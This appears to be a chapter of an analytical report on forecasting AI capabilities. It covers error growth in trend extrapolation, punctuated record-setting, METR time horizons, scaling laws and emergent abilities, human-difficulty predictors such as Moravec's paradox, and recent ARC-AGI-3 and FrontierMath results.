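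### How quickly extrapolations go wrong

Small errors can add up and make a forecast fail, just as large jumps can. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) used the historical costs of 53 technologies to work out how fast these errors accumulate. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random shock with standard deviation σ. The shocks are permanent, so if a lucky discovery makes solar panels 20% cheaper than expected, later prices continue from the new level.

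To forecast *T* years ahead, one takes the average yearly change over the past *m* years and extends it from the latest value. This can go wrong for two reasons. New shocks will arrive in each of the *T* years, which contributes σ²*T* to the expected squared error. The estimated drift is also a little off, because past shocks distorted it. Its squared error is σ²/*m*, and the forecaster repeats the same mistake every year for *T* years, which contributes σ²*T*²/*m*. Together,

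expected squared error = σ²(*T* + *T*²/*m*)

With ten years of data, the part in brackets is 5 + 25/10 = 7.5 for a forecast five years ahead, and 10 + 100/10 = 20 for one ten years ahead. The typical error is the square root, so it grows from 2.7σ to 4.5σ. This table applies the formula to four of the technologies, again assuming ten years of data:

| Technology | Average yearly fall in cost | σ | Typical error after 5 years | Typical error after 10 years | The same errors in years of progress |
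|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-density polyethylene | 10% | 0.06 | factor of 1.2 | factor of 1.3 | 1.6 and 2.7 |
| Transistors | 39% | 0.24 | factor of 1.9 | factor of 2.9 | 1.3 and 2.1 |
| Computer memory (DRAM) | 36% | 0.38 | factor of 2.8 | factor of 5.5 | 2.3 and 3.8 |
| DNA sequencing | 57% | 0.83 | factor of 9.7 | factor of 41 | 2.7 and 4.4 |

A ten-year forecast for DNA sequencing could easily be wrong by a factor of 41, while one for polyethylene would probably be within a third. The errors in the last column, which come from dividing by the drift, are much more alike because technologies that improve faster also tend to improve less steadily. Farmer and Lafond found that σ was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the drift. For a fast-improving technology, a forecast based on ten years of data should therefore predict the date of a milestone ten years away to within about three and a half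 years, roughly two times out of three.

These figures are slightly optimistic. A forecaster must also estimate σ from the same ten years, which raises the typical error by 13%. In addition, one year's shock tends to carry over into the next.

Farmer and Lafond tested the method by making forecasts from each point in the past as if they did not know what came next. They made 6,391 forecasts up to twenty years ahead, each based on only five yearly changes. The errors grew much as the theory predicted once Farmer and Lafond allowed for the carry-over between years. The records include several breaks in trend, but these were not large or common enough to ruin the method.

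The test left out 13 of the original 66 technologies because they showed no clear improvement. One of them was nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. A forecaster in 1960 could not have known to leave it out, so the results make technology in general look more predictable than it was. The results are most relevant to a technology that is already improving steadily.

A new kind of AI would have a short record or none. If *m* is 2, the ten-year error rises from 4.5σ to 7.7σ, which is almost six years of progress for a fast-improving technology. Even this estimate assumes that someone has built the new system and measured it for two years.

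### Long waits and bursts of records

Yearly costs leave out the individual attempts behind them. Yin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, collected 6.8 million solutions to about 6,700 tasks, including new superconductors, protein structures, AI benchmarks, programming contests and Formula 1 laps. They put the attempts at each task in order and noted each one that beat all earlier attempts.

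The simplest theory treats attempts as independent draws from an unchanging pool. The latest of *n* attempts is then as likely as any other to be the best, so its chance of setting a record is 1/*n*. The expected number of records is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n* ≈ ln *n* + 0.58

which is 5.2 after 100 attempts and only 9.8 after 10,000. An opposite theory gives every attempt the same chance of improving on the best so far, so the number of records grows in proportion to *n*. All nine sets of data fell between the two. Records became rarer as attempts accumulated, but much more slowly than 1/*n*.

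New records came in bursts. Most attempts fell within a few long periods when nobody beat the record, and the longer a task had gone without a new record, the longer it usually took to set the next one.

Yin and Wang explain this with a model in which a solution has many parts, each with its own score. Some attempts are resets, where the inventor draws new scores for every part. The rest are refinements, where the inventor takes the best solution so far and redraws one part's score until it improves, then moves on to the next part. The next part may be easy to improve, so one record can quickly follow another. When a part already has a high score, refinement can stall for a long time.

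In this model the number of records grows roughly as *n*/ln *n*. Going from 100 attempts to 10,000 multiplies the expected number by about 50, compared with 1.9 for independent attempts and 100 for a constant chance of success. If *q* attempts have passed since the last record, the chance that the next one takes at least *w* more is about

*n*/(*n* + *w*) × *q*/(*q* + *w*)

Each factor has the same form as Lindy's law. The factor for resets counts all attempts, while the factor for refinements counts only those since the last record. After 1,000 attempts, the median wait for the next record is about 10 more attempts if the last record came 10 attempts ago, and about 84 if it came 100 attempts ago. The time since the last record is therefore a useful guide to how soon the next one will come.

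Early luck has a lasting effect in the model, so the number of records a task will have in the distant future is hard to predict. If records were independent and a task averaged 1,000 of them, the standard deviation would be at most 32, or 3% of the average. In the model, it is about a third of the average after 10,000 attempts. Two similar tasks can therefore end up with very different numbers of records, with no way to tell at the start which will have more.

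The model's main predictions are the same whether resets make up 1% of attempts or 90%, because refinements produce nearly all the records. A long list of AI records therefore gives almost no evidence of how often people try something completely new or when such an attempt will next succeed.

The evidence about AI itself is also thinner than the total suggests. It covers 10,439 algorithms on 385 tasks, an average of 27 per task, and researchers seldom publish methods that score badly. Yin and Wang count every record equally, however small the improvement, and measure the wait between records in attempts, not years. If researchers make twice as many attempts per year, a wait of the same number of attempts lasts half as long.

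Progress also depends on access to the best existing solution. In one series of programming contests, participants set about 2.3 times as many records when they could see the leading entry as when they could not. Leading AI companies now keep much of their work secret, so outsiders may make fewer advances than they did when researchers published most methods.

*Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) studied progress by calendar year in 1.74 million electronic components from distributors' catalogues. It counted an advance whenever the best products improved by more than about 26% between observations. In the 29 capabilities examined most closely, 49 of 63 bursts of advance lasted one year. In three-year periods that began with an advance, the first year accounted for 79% of the total gain on average.

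They then tried to predict advances in 204 capabilities. One model used four facts about past progress, and another added twenty about the market, such as the number of products and the competition between manufacturers. The extra data made the forecasts worse in 15 of 19 test years. When the larger model gave a 30–40% chance of an advance, one happened only 10% of the time. It had probably found patterns in the early years that did not last. The data contained no prices or sales, so other market information might still help.

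Even the simpler model did no better than giving every case the same chance of an advance. Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.098. Advances occurred in 262 of the 2,393 cases, so a constant forecast of 11% would have scored 0.0975. This seems to conflict with Yin and Wang's finding that recent records help to predict the next one. The results probably differ because Yin and Wang counted every improvement, however small, while M'Hamdi and Jeong counted only large ones. Large improvements are much harder to time than small ones, which follow each other closely.

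Extra data has also added little to forecasts of more ordinary progress, such as falling costs. *Wright's law* predicts a technology's cost from how much of it people have produced, while the generalised version of *Moore's law* uses only time. According to *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), Wright's law did only slightly better, and their errors were usually similar in size and direction.

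### Has AI progress sped up?

Both of the main public measures of general AI progress suggest that it has sped up. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI reports that the best score grew by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. A forecaster who extended the earlier rate from April 2024 would have been about two years behind by September 2026. A later Epoch AI analysis gives 14 points a year from September 2024 to September 2026, so the new rate has been fairly steady.

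An analyst who tries many dates and reports the one with the sharpest bend in the trend can easily find a change of pace by accident. *TasteVal* (2026), which measures how well AI systems judge research experiments, accounts for this well. It fitted separate lines before and after each model's release and chose the date that most improved the fit. It then resampled its data 1,000 times and chose the date again each time, so the margin of error for the new pace included uncertainty about when that pace began.

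The other measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes successfully in half of its attempts. Sarma and colleagues report that it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and has possibly doubled faster since then. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days.

One comparison gives a sense of the difference. METR put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, at 60 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 followed 346 days later, in February 2026. With a doubling every 207 days, just under seven months, the expected horizon was

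60 × 2^(346/207) ≈ 191 minutes

METR measured 719. Going from 191 to 719 takes 1.9 doublings, or 396 days at the old pace, so the result was about 13 months ahead of the trend.

The two measurements use slightly different methods. In March 2026 METR corrected its statistical model, which lowered the values for recent systems by up to 20%. Only the 719-minute figure includes this correction. METR had also changed its set of tasks since it first found the seven-month doubling time. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared seven systems that METR had tested on both sets and found that each doubling on the old set corresponded to a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. Part of the apparent acceleration may therefore come from the change of tasks.

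| Assumption | Expected in February 2026 | Lead over the trend |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes, doubling every 207 days | 191 minutes | 13 months |
| Starting value cut by the full 20% | 153 minutes | 15 months |
| METR's long-run pace on the new tasks, 196 days | 204 minutes | 12 months |
| 207 days converted with Costa's estimate, 172 days | 243 minutes | 9 months |

Costa's estimate is uncertain because it comes from only seven systems, but the lead remains after every correction in the table. The lead is only about a tenth of the smallest jump AI Impacts would count.

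Farmer and Lafond's formula gives an estimate of how surprised a forecaster should have been. A doubling every 207 days is a drift of 1.22 a year on their logarithmic scale. Their relation between drift and σ gives a σ of about 0.95. With six years of data, the typical error after 346 days would be 0.99. The actual error was the logarithm of 719/191, or 1.33. The probability of an error at least that large in that direction is about 9%, or 3.5 bits of surprise.

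That calculation goes beyond what their results cover, since none of their technologies improved as fast and they studied costs, not abilities. Picking out Opus 4.6 because it did so well also exaggerates the surprise. But the calculation suggests that Opus 4.6's result was within the range a careful forecaster would have allowed for. Someone who extended the old trend and expected it to be accurate to within a month or two would have been badly wrong.

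*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models that took different tests on one scale and extends the trend by three years. It forecasts a time horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. Even this wide interval assumes that the trend will not change, although according to the paper it may have changed before.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits METR's data with S-shaped curves, which rise quickly and then level off, and treats the step-by-step reasoning of recent models as a separate advance. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then levels off unless there is another advance as large as reasoning. Both kinds of curve fit the existing data, so those data cannot be used to choose between them.

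METR's tests may not decide between the two forecasts either. In May 2026 METR warned that its current tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) notes that it seems hard to measure horizons beyond the longest tasks that people have completed for comparison, which take up to 30 hours. The two forecasts began to diverge at about the point where the measurements became unreliable. Epoch's index had not levelled off by September 2026, but this is weak evidence against the plateau because it covers only two months.

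### Will progress stay continuous?

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) bases Google DeepMind's safety plans partly on "approximate continuity", the assumption that general AI abilities will grow fairly smoothly, without large jumps, as computation, data and research effort increase. The assumption does not extend to growth over calendar time. If AI systems begin to do most AI research, research effort could multiply within months, and abilities could rise sharply while still growing smoothly relative to effort. The assumption is useful to developers who can track these inputs and test each new system, but nobody can use it to predict a date without knowing how fast the inputs will grow.

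Their main argument from history is that large jumps are rare when many people are working hard to improve something. Progress then comes from many separate lines of research, and a breakthrough in one is only a small part of the total. If the lines depend on each other, the slowest ones hold back the rest. They cite AI Impacts' work as evidence. Its bias towards dramatic cases strengthens their argument, because even a search for jumps found few large and robust ones.

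The averaging argument is weaker if progress in the different lines of research has a shared cause. Suppose that overall progress is the average of 100 lines, each with a standard deviation of 1. If the lines are independent, the average has a standard deviation of 0.1. If every pair has a correlation of 0.25, the average has a standard deviation of 0.51, and adding more lines hardly reduces it. Modern AI systems use much the same kind of model for mathematics, programming and conversation, so one improvement can help all of them. Shah and colleagues assume only that the lines are partly independent, which is reasonable, but partial independence still allows moderate surprises.

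They also point to AI's record, in which average scores across many tests have risen smoothly and sudden gains have mostly affected single tasks. They found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90% correct in one step, and their two examples each involved about ten times as much training computation. This is good evidence about language models, although the steps between models could grow if developers released them less often.

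Outsiders can't easily check the claim for the newest systems. Testing for continuity requires data on what went into a system and what it can do, and Costa found public figures for both training computation and METR's horizon for only seven of 62 selected systems. All 35 systems with downloadable weights had a computation estimate, but none had a horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 26 had a horizon, but 19 had no computation estimate, including all those released in 2026. The sample is incomplete, and companies have better data on their own models. But a smooth line through seven points, all from closed systems, would be weak support for such an important assumption.

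The sources also overlap, with METR supplying 52 of the 71 quantitative results (73%) in Costa's audit. If METR's tasks suit the strengths of language models, all 52 results will be biased in the same direction, and collecting more of them will not reveal the bias. Costa calculates that reliably detecting a 10% change of scale would require testing about 31 systems, instead of seven, on both versions of METR's tasks.

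Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their historical argument may fail after a large enough paradigm change, which could bring new problems and a different rate of progress. They see no mature alternative close to competing with current methods, but acknowledge that this does not settle the matter. For example, aeroplanes did not come close to the record for crossing the Atlantic until the year they broke it. But their speed and range were public, so a forecaster could have compared them with the width of the ocean. For a new kind of AI, it is much less clear which early measurements would matter or what values they would have to reach.

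## Tests of whether scale or human difficulty predicts what AI can do

The developers of almost any AI system know how much computation they used to train it, and anyone can find out how hard its intended tasks are for people. Forecasters would like to use either fact to predict what the next system will be able to do. Researchers have tried both on language models, with mixed results.

### From training error to skills

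A scaling law predicts a language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. A widely used form, which DeepMind researchers fitted in 2022, is

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*N* is the number of weights in the network, and *D* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and training text, since nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers estimate the constants by training many smaller models. With the DeepMind team's constants, a model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens has a loss of 1.94. Making both ten times larger takes about a hundred times as much computation and lowers the loss to 1.81.

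The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 1.94 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−1.94), or 14%, and a loss of 1.81 to 16%. Developers can predict such an improvement quite accurately, but they can't infer from it whether the larger model will repair a program or prove a theorem.

Skills can also improve much more abruptly than the loss. Suppose that a task has ten steps, that the model must get every step right, and that mistakes on different steps are independent. If the model's accuracy on each step is *p*, it completes the task with probability *p*¹⁰:

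| Accuracy on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

On a test of 100 such tasks, a model with 60% accuracy per step would still be more likely than not to score zero. Its developers would see no sign of the skill, although the model might be only two or three improvements away from it.

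### The dispute over emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. They concluded that nobody could predict such abilities just by extrapolating from smaller models. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) argued that the loss is predictable enough to encourage developers to build larger models, but that they can't foresee which specific abilities those models will have.

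In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues replied that the jumps might come from the way researchers scored the tests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, explains their argument. If a test gives credit only for a completely correct answer, scores jump once models reach a certain size. If researchers instead record the probability that the same models give to each correct token, the results follow a smooth curve.

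Another survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), finds that smoother measures remove some but not all of the jumps. When researchers train the same network several times from different random starting points, some runs may learn a skill while others don't, with few results in between. The average over many runs can still rise gradually with size, because larger networks succeed more often. But a developer who can afford only one run of the largest model could at best give a probability that it will learn the skill.

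Forecasters need to know whether anyone could have measured the smooth quantity beforehand and extrapolated it accurately enough. That matters more to them than whether the jumps are real. In the ten-step task, a forecast of 85% accuracy per step implies 20% success on the whole task, and a forecast of 95% implies 60%. The all-or-nothing score is also often the one that matters, because a program with nine of its ten parts correct usually doesn't work.

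The scale used to report scores can also change how fast progress appears. Costa compared six systems on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. Each gain on MMLU went with a gain about 1.3 times as large on MMLU-Pro when measured in percentage points, but the gains were roughly equal in log-odds, which are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) for a score of *p*.

### Predicting particular skills

Predictions based on scale have sometimes succeeded. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's pass rate on a set of coding problems using models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation. But it also reported a test on which larger models had done increasingly worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

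Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often such predictions are possible. They looked for a formula of the kind

*y* = *a* exp(*cx*) + *b*

where *y* is the score on a task and *x* measures the model's error on text it has not seen. Of the 46 tasks they re-examined from an earlier study, only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly enough to follow such a formula closely. On the other 28, scores fell as models got better at predicting text, rose and then fell, varied erratically, showed no trend, or suddenly took off.

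The text used to measure the error could even reverse a conclusion. On one reading test, models trained on one collection of web text seemed to improve faster than models trained on another, but the order switched when Lourie and colleagues measured the error on computer code instead of web text. A common-sense test gave an up-and-down trend in one research project and a clean trend in another, possibly because the projects set it up differently.

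The 61% figure does not mean that 61% of skills are unpredictable. One yes-or-no reading test showed no trend in the second project because its models were too similar, and the trend was clearer in the first project, whose models varied more. The second project's models had at most a billion weights, which is tiny by current standards. Lourie and colleagues also say that better methods may solve some of these problems. But a forecaster with only small models to work with faces the same difficulty.

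Later methods make smaller errors by using more information. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to predict a model's future scores from its past scores and its errors on individual tokens. The network's average error across 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard S-shaped formula, and it worked on model families that were not in its training data. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) includes the length of the prompt in its formula and reports accurate predictions for versions of two of Meta's Llama-2 models.

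The method's average error of 2% is impressive, but it could include large errors on the tasks that matter most. If the method predicted 65 of 66 tasks perfectly and missed a jump from 0% to 100% on the other, its average error would be only 1.5%. It also needs earlier scores, so it is better suited to predicting how far a skill will improve than when a missing skill will first appear.

### Moravec's paradox

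The difficulty of a task for people can be a poor guide to how soon machines will do it, though forecasters without such records often rely on it. Hans Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that it had been fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. This became known as Moravec's paradox.

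His explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing, balancing and grasping for hundreds of millions of years, and evolution has made these skills so efficient that people use them without noticing any effort. Abstract reasoning is much more recent, and people find it hard because evolution has had little time to improve it. How hard a task feels depends partly on how well evolution has prepared people for it, so there is no particular reason to expect the same tasks to be hard for a machine with a different origin.

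Moravec's paradox fits the cases where robots still could not fold laundry or assemble Lego by the dates researchers had forecast. It is weaker as a forecasting rule, because people usually support it with striking examples and leave out tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both. Contrary to the paradox, computers learned to recognise objects in photographs, a skill people develop as infants, years before they could do research-level mathematics. The paradox is a good reason to doubt that AI will master tasks in the order of their difficulty for people, but it doesn't provide a reliable order to use instead.

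*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) mentions simple spatial reasoning and intuitive physics as tasks that people do quickly but that are hard for AI systems. Similar mismatches occur in office work. Epoch AI's *where is my ten minute agi* cites OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks that people completed about 73% of the time, taking a median of 112 seconds. The best systems then scored a little over 40%, yet they could quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read. By the end of 2025, however, the best system roughly matched people on OSWorld.

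### Human working time as a measure of difficulty

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, has made the most influential attempt to measure human difficulty numerically. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software and AI research. One of the shortest is to identify which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person about three seconds. A typical one-hour task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, and an eight-hour one is to make a financial testing tool run 30 times faster. Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts, and the paper defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts.

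AI systems then try each task about eight times. For each system, METR fits a curve in which the log-odds of success fall steadily as the task gets longer:

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = β log₂(*h*/*t*)

Here *t* is the human time for the task, and *h* is the system's time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the right-hand side is zero, so the chance of success is 50%. The slope β is about 0.6 on METR's tasks, so doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by e^0.6, or about 1.8.

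The same formula gives horizons for other success rates. An 80% chance of success means log-odds of ln 4, or 1.39, which requires a task 1.39/0.6 = 2.3 halvings shorter than *h*. The 80% horizon should therefore be about a fifth of the 50% horizon, and Kwa and colleagues found that it was four to six times shorter. A 99% chance requires a task about 200 times shorter, so a system with a 12-hour horizon would be that reliable only on tasks of under four minutes. (This last figure extends the curve further than the data can support.)

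The time a task takes humans was a good predictor overall. Its logarithm explained about 83% of the variation in average success between tasks, even though it takes no account of how the machine works. The wide range of tasks helps, because the longest takes about 100,000 times as long as the shortest, and almost any sensible measure of difficulty would separate recognising a file name from a day of engineering.

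Within a narrower range of task lengths, the time people need can fail to predict how difficult a task is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's enlarged set of 228 tasks, using a flexible curve to relate human time to difficulty for AI. The curve was nearly flat between about two and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range that took people longer were hardly any more difficult for AI. Raising a horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, even though METR's graph shows both as the same tenfold increase.

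The time a task takes humans also doesn't show which tasks of a given length a system will usually complete. When systems attempted the same task repeatedly, 83% of the sets of attempts were all successes or all failures. If the chance of success depended only on task length, and each attempt were independent, the figure would have been about 60%. A system with a one-hour horizon therefore usually succeeds on some one-hour tasks and usually fails on others, rather than having an even chance on each.

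This doesn't undermine METR's finding of rapid growth. The re-analysis also estimated each system's ability without converting it into human time, and after rescaling, the results were almost identical to METR's. AI systems have improved steadily on these tasks, but an extra hour of horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of improvement.

The units also depend on which people METR times. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that METR recruits them mainly through its staff's professional networks. They must pass a qualifying task and have either a degree from a top-100 university or more than three years' relevant experience. They are skilled, but they don't know the project. When Kwa and colleagues tested real repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. AI systems performed about as well as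 the contractors' times predicted, and worse than the maintainers' times predicted. At a doubling every seven months, switching from one group's times to the other's would move a forecast date by 16 to 29 months.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares an eight-hour horizon to what a new employee or remote contractor could do in that time, not what an experienced employee could.

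### Where longer tasks are not harder

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to nine other benchmarks. The time a task takes humans predicted AI success even better in competitive programming than in METR's original tasks. Horizons for using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, but were growing at a similar rate, about two years behind. A forecaster who assumed that a one-hour horizon applied to every kind of work would have been badly wrong about when AI would reach it in computer use, but could have roughly estimated the delay after seeing both trends.

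Other measures of task size predicted AI performance poorly. On a set of freelance programming jobs, the price of a job did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR suspects that long videos don't require many more steps of reasoning than short ones, which would explain why the score fell so little. A person can also skip through a video, so its length is a poor measure of how long a person needs to answer questions about it.

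*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of ordinary work, found only a weak link between how long a task takes people and whether AI succeeds at it. The study gave 41 language models tasks from more than 6,000 entries in a US government catalogue of what workers do. Experienced workers made over 60,000 judgements of whether a manager would accept the result without edits. The models were only about 6.6 percentage points less likely to succeed at a task that took people ten times as long. In roughly half of the job families, task length had no statistically significant effect.

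In METR's units, that slope is about 0.08 per doubling of task length, compared with 0.6 for METR's own tasks. METR regards a slope below 0.25 as too weak for a time horizon to be meaningful. The figures from Mertens and colleagues show why. The length of task that models could complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, but their success rate rose by only about 8 to 10 percentage points a year. Success depends so little on task length that a 2.5-point rise in the success rate near 50% more than doubles the horizon.

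The slope also affects how sudden progress feels. If it is steep, AI may quickly go from nearly always failing at a worker's tasks to nearly always succeeding, which Mertens and colleagues call a crashing wave. If it is shallow, performance improves gradually across short and long tasks together, like a rising tide. Their results support the gradual pattern, but the study probably makes progress look smoother than it is. The workers estimated how long tasks took, and random errors in those estimates flatten the slope. The researchers had also used GPT-4 to remove tasks on which AI seemed unlikely to save much time. In addition, an answer that looks acceptable to a manager may still contain mistakes that a software test would catch.

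*BRIDGE* (2026) estimates how long a task would take a person by working out its difficulty from AI results and converting that into human time. This would avoid paying people to attempt every new benchmark. But the conversion can be accurate only where human time closely tracks AI difficulty, and studies such as Mertens's suggest that it does not for much ordinary work.

### Easy questions that models get wrong

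Human difficulty predicts a model's average score better than it predicts individual answers. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) found that questions that are easy for people also tend to be easier for models. But larger models, including those trained to follow instructions, still had no range of easy questions that they answered reliably.

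Some AI errors are very unlike a person's. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on word puzzles with spelling rules. Models missed words such as "data" and "papa" more than 92% of the time, although people found them easy and the words were clearly in the models' vocabulary. They missed "loll" 98% of the time, while 83% of people found it. This is probably because language models process text in chunks instead of individual letters. Puzzle difficulty was also more similar between models than between any model and people, though the paper measured the two kinds of similarity somewhat differently.

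*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) found no reliable link between how much human graders disagreed about a pupil's short answer and how badly models graded it. People disagree when the marking guide is vague, whereas a child's spelling may cause a model to misgrade an answer. This is weaker evidence than the word puzzles, because disagreement between graders is not quite the same as difficulty.

Language models predict only weakly which questions people will find hard. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), GPT-5's rankings had a correlation of only 0.34 with human difficulty, compared with 0.44 for the older GPT-4.1. The models' rankings resembled each other more than they resembled the human results. Yet *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) found that a simple formula could recover human difficulty ratings from models' internal activity, and that this signal grew stronger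 as training improved the models' mathematics. The models seem to contain a good deal of information about what people find hard, which they may have learned from human writing, but this doesn't make the same things hard for them.

### Several kinds of difficulty

A single difficulty rating may be a poor predictor of what a machine with uneven abilities can do. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rate each question on 18 scales, including logical reasoning, knowledge of particular subjects and understanding other people's minds. The ratings run from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. A question about where someone will look for a marble that another person has secretly moved might rate 4 for understanding minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

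The researchers then estimate a system's ability on the same scales. If a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the system will probably fail because the question demands 4 on the second scale and the system has only 2. Someone who compared averages would expect it to succeed easily, since its average ability is 2.25 and the average demand is 1.25.

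One scale measures how much work a question bundles together. Ten simple additions are harder to get entirely right than one, but they don't require a better understanding of arithmetic. The scale separates failures caused by accumulated errors from those caused by a missing skill. A forecaster needs to know which is holding a system back, because a small gain in accuracy can quickly fix accumulated errors but may do nothing about a missing skill.

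Zhou and colleagues used a language model to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, and tested 15 models on them. They report that the ratings predicted performance better than less interpretable methods did, especially on tasks and benchmarks the predictor had not seen, which is more useful to a forecaster than success on familiar tests. But they took most of their scales from human psychology. They also need a system's results before they can estimate its abilities, so the method can predict how an existing system will do on a new task, but not what one that has not been built will be able to do.

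### Research mathematics and simple games

Two benchmarks show the sharpest recent contrast between what is hard for people and what is hard for machines. FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level mathematics problems that most people couldn't begin to solve. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based puzzle games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people with no preparation solved all 135 games.

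QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI corrected errors in the test's problems between the two results, so the scores are not for exactly the same test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the setup that treats all companies' models alike. People find FrontierMath Tier 4 harder than ARC-AGI-3, so a forecast based on human difficulty would have ranked Astra's two scores in the wrong order.

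The mismatch had been even larger that summer. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI says it was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which it credits with proving a long-standing mathematical conjecture, did so badly at simple two-dimensional games.

But the gap closed quickly. The best score when ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026 was 0.5%, after ARC Prize revised its first results. The record then rose as follows, with the middle scores from Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*:

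| System | Score | Odds, compared with the previous record |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | 3.0 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 5.6 times |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 5.1 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 3.9 times |

Nobody appears to have reported a higher score in that setup by early October 2026.

Record scores on the benchmark barely rose in percentage points at first, then rose sharply. The rise looks much steadier when measured by the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), with each new record three to six times the one before. Many supposedly emergent abilities had also looked steadier on a different scale. This pattern is easy to find afterwards in five results, and it doesn't predict when the next record will come. Still, when the record was only 7.8%, Alberto noted that extending the trend would saturate the benchmark by the end of the year. That projection was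 a better guide than the low score.

The scoring rule also makes progress look abrupt. A system's score on each level is calculated by dividing the human number of moves by the system's own and squaring the result, up to a maximum of 100%. A system scores 6% if it needs four times as many moves as the human standard, 25% if it needs twice as many, and 100% if it needs the same number. Steadily reducing wasted moves would therefore raise the score steeply, even if the system solved no additional levels.

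Astra's 62.7% is measured against the second-best of ten first-time players. A typical person would also score below 100%, so comparing Astra's score with 100% for people is misleading. ARC Prize also reports that Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, though this figure probably comes from a more favourable setup.

In that setup, which keeps the model's earlier reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, Astra scored 99.9%. The standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The 37-point gap between the two setups is larger than the gap between Opus 5 and Astra in the standard setup. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8% officially and 38.3% with OpenAI's settings. François Chollet, who created the benchmark, accepts general settings that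 any customer can use, but not software written specially for the test. On that view, a poor memory setup explains much of the models' apparent lack of ability in July.

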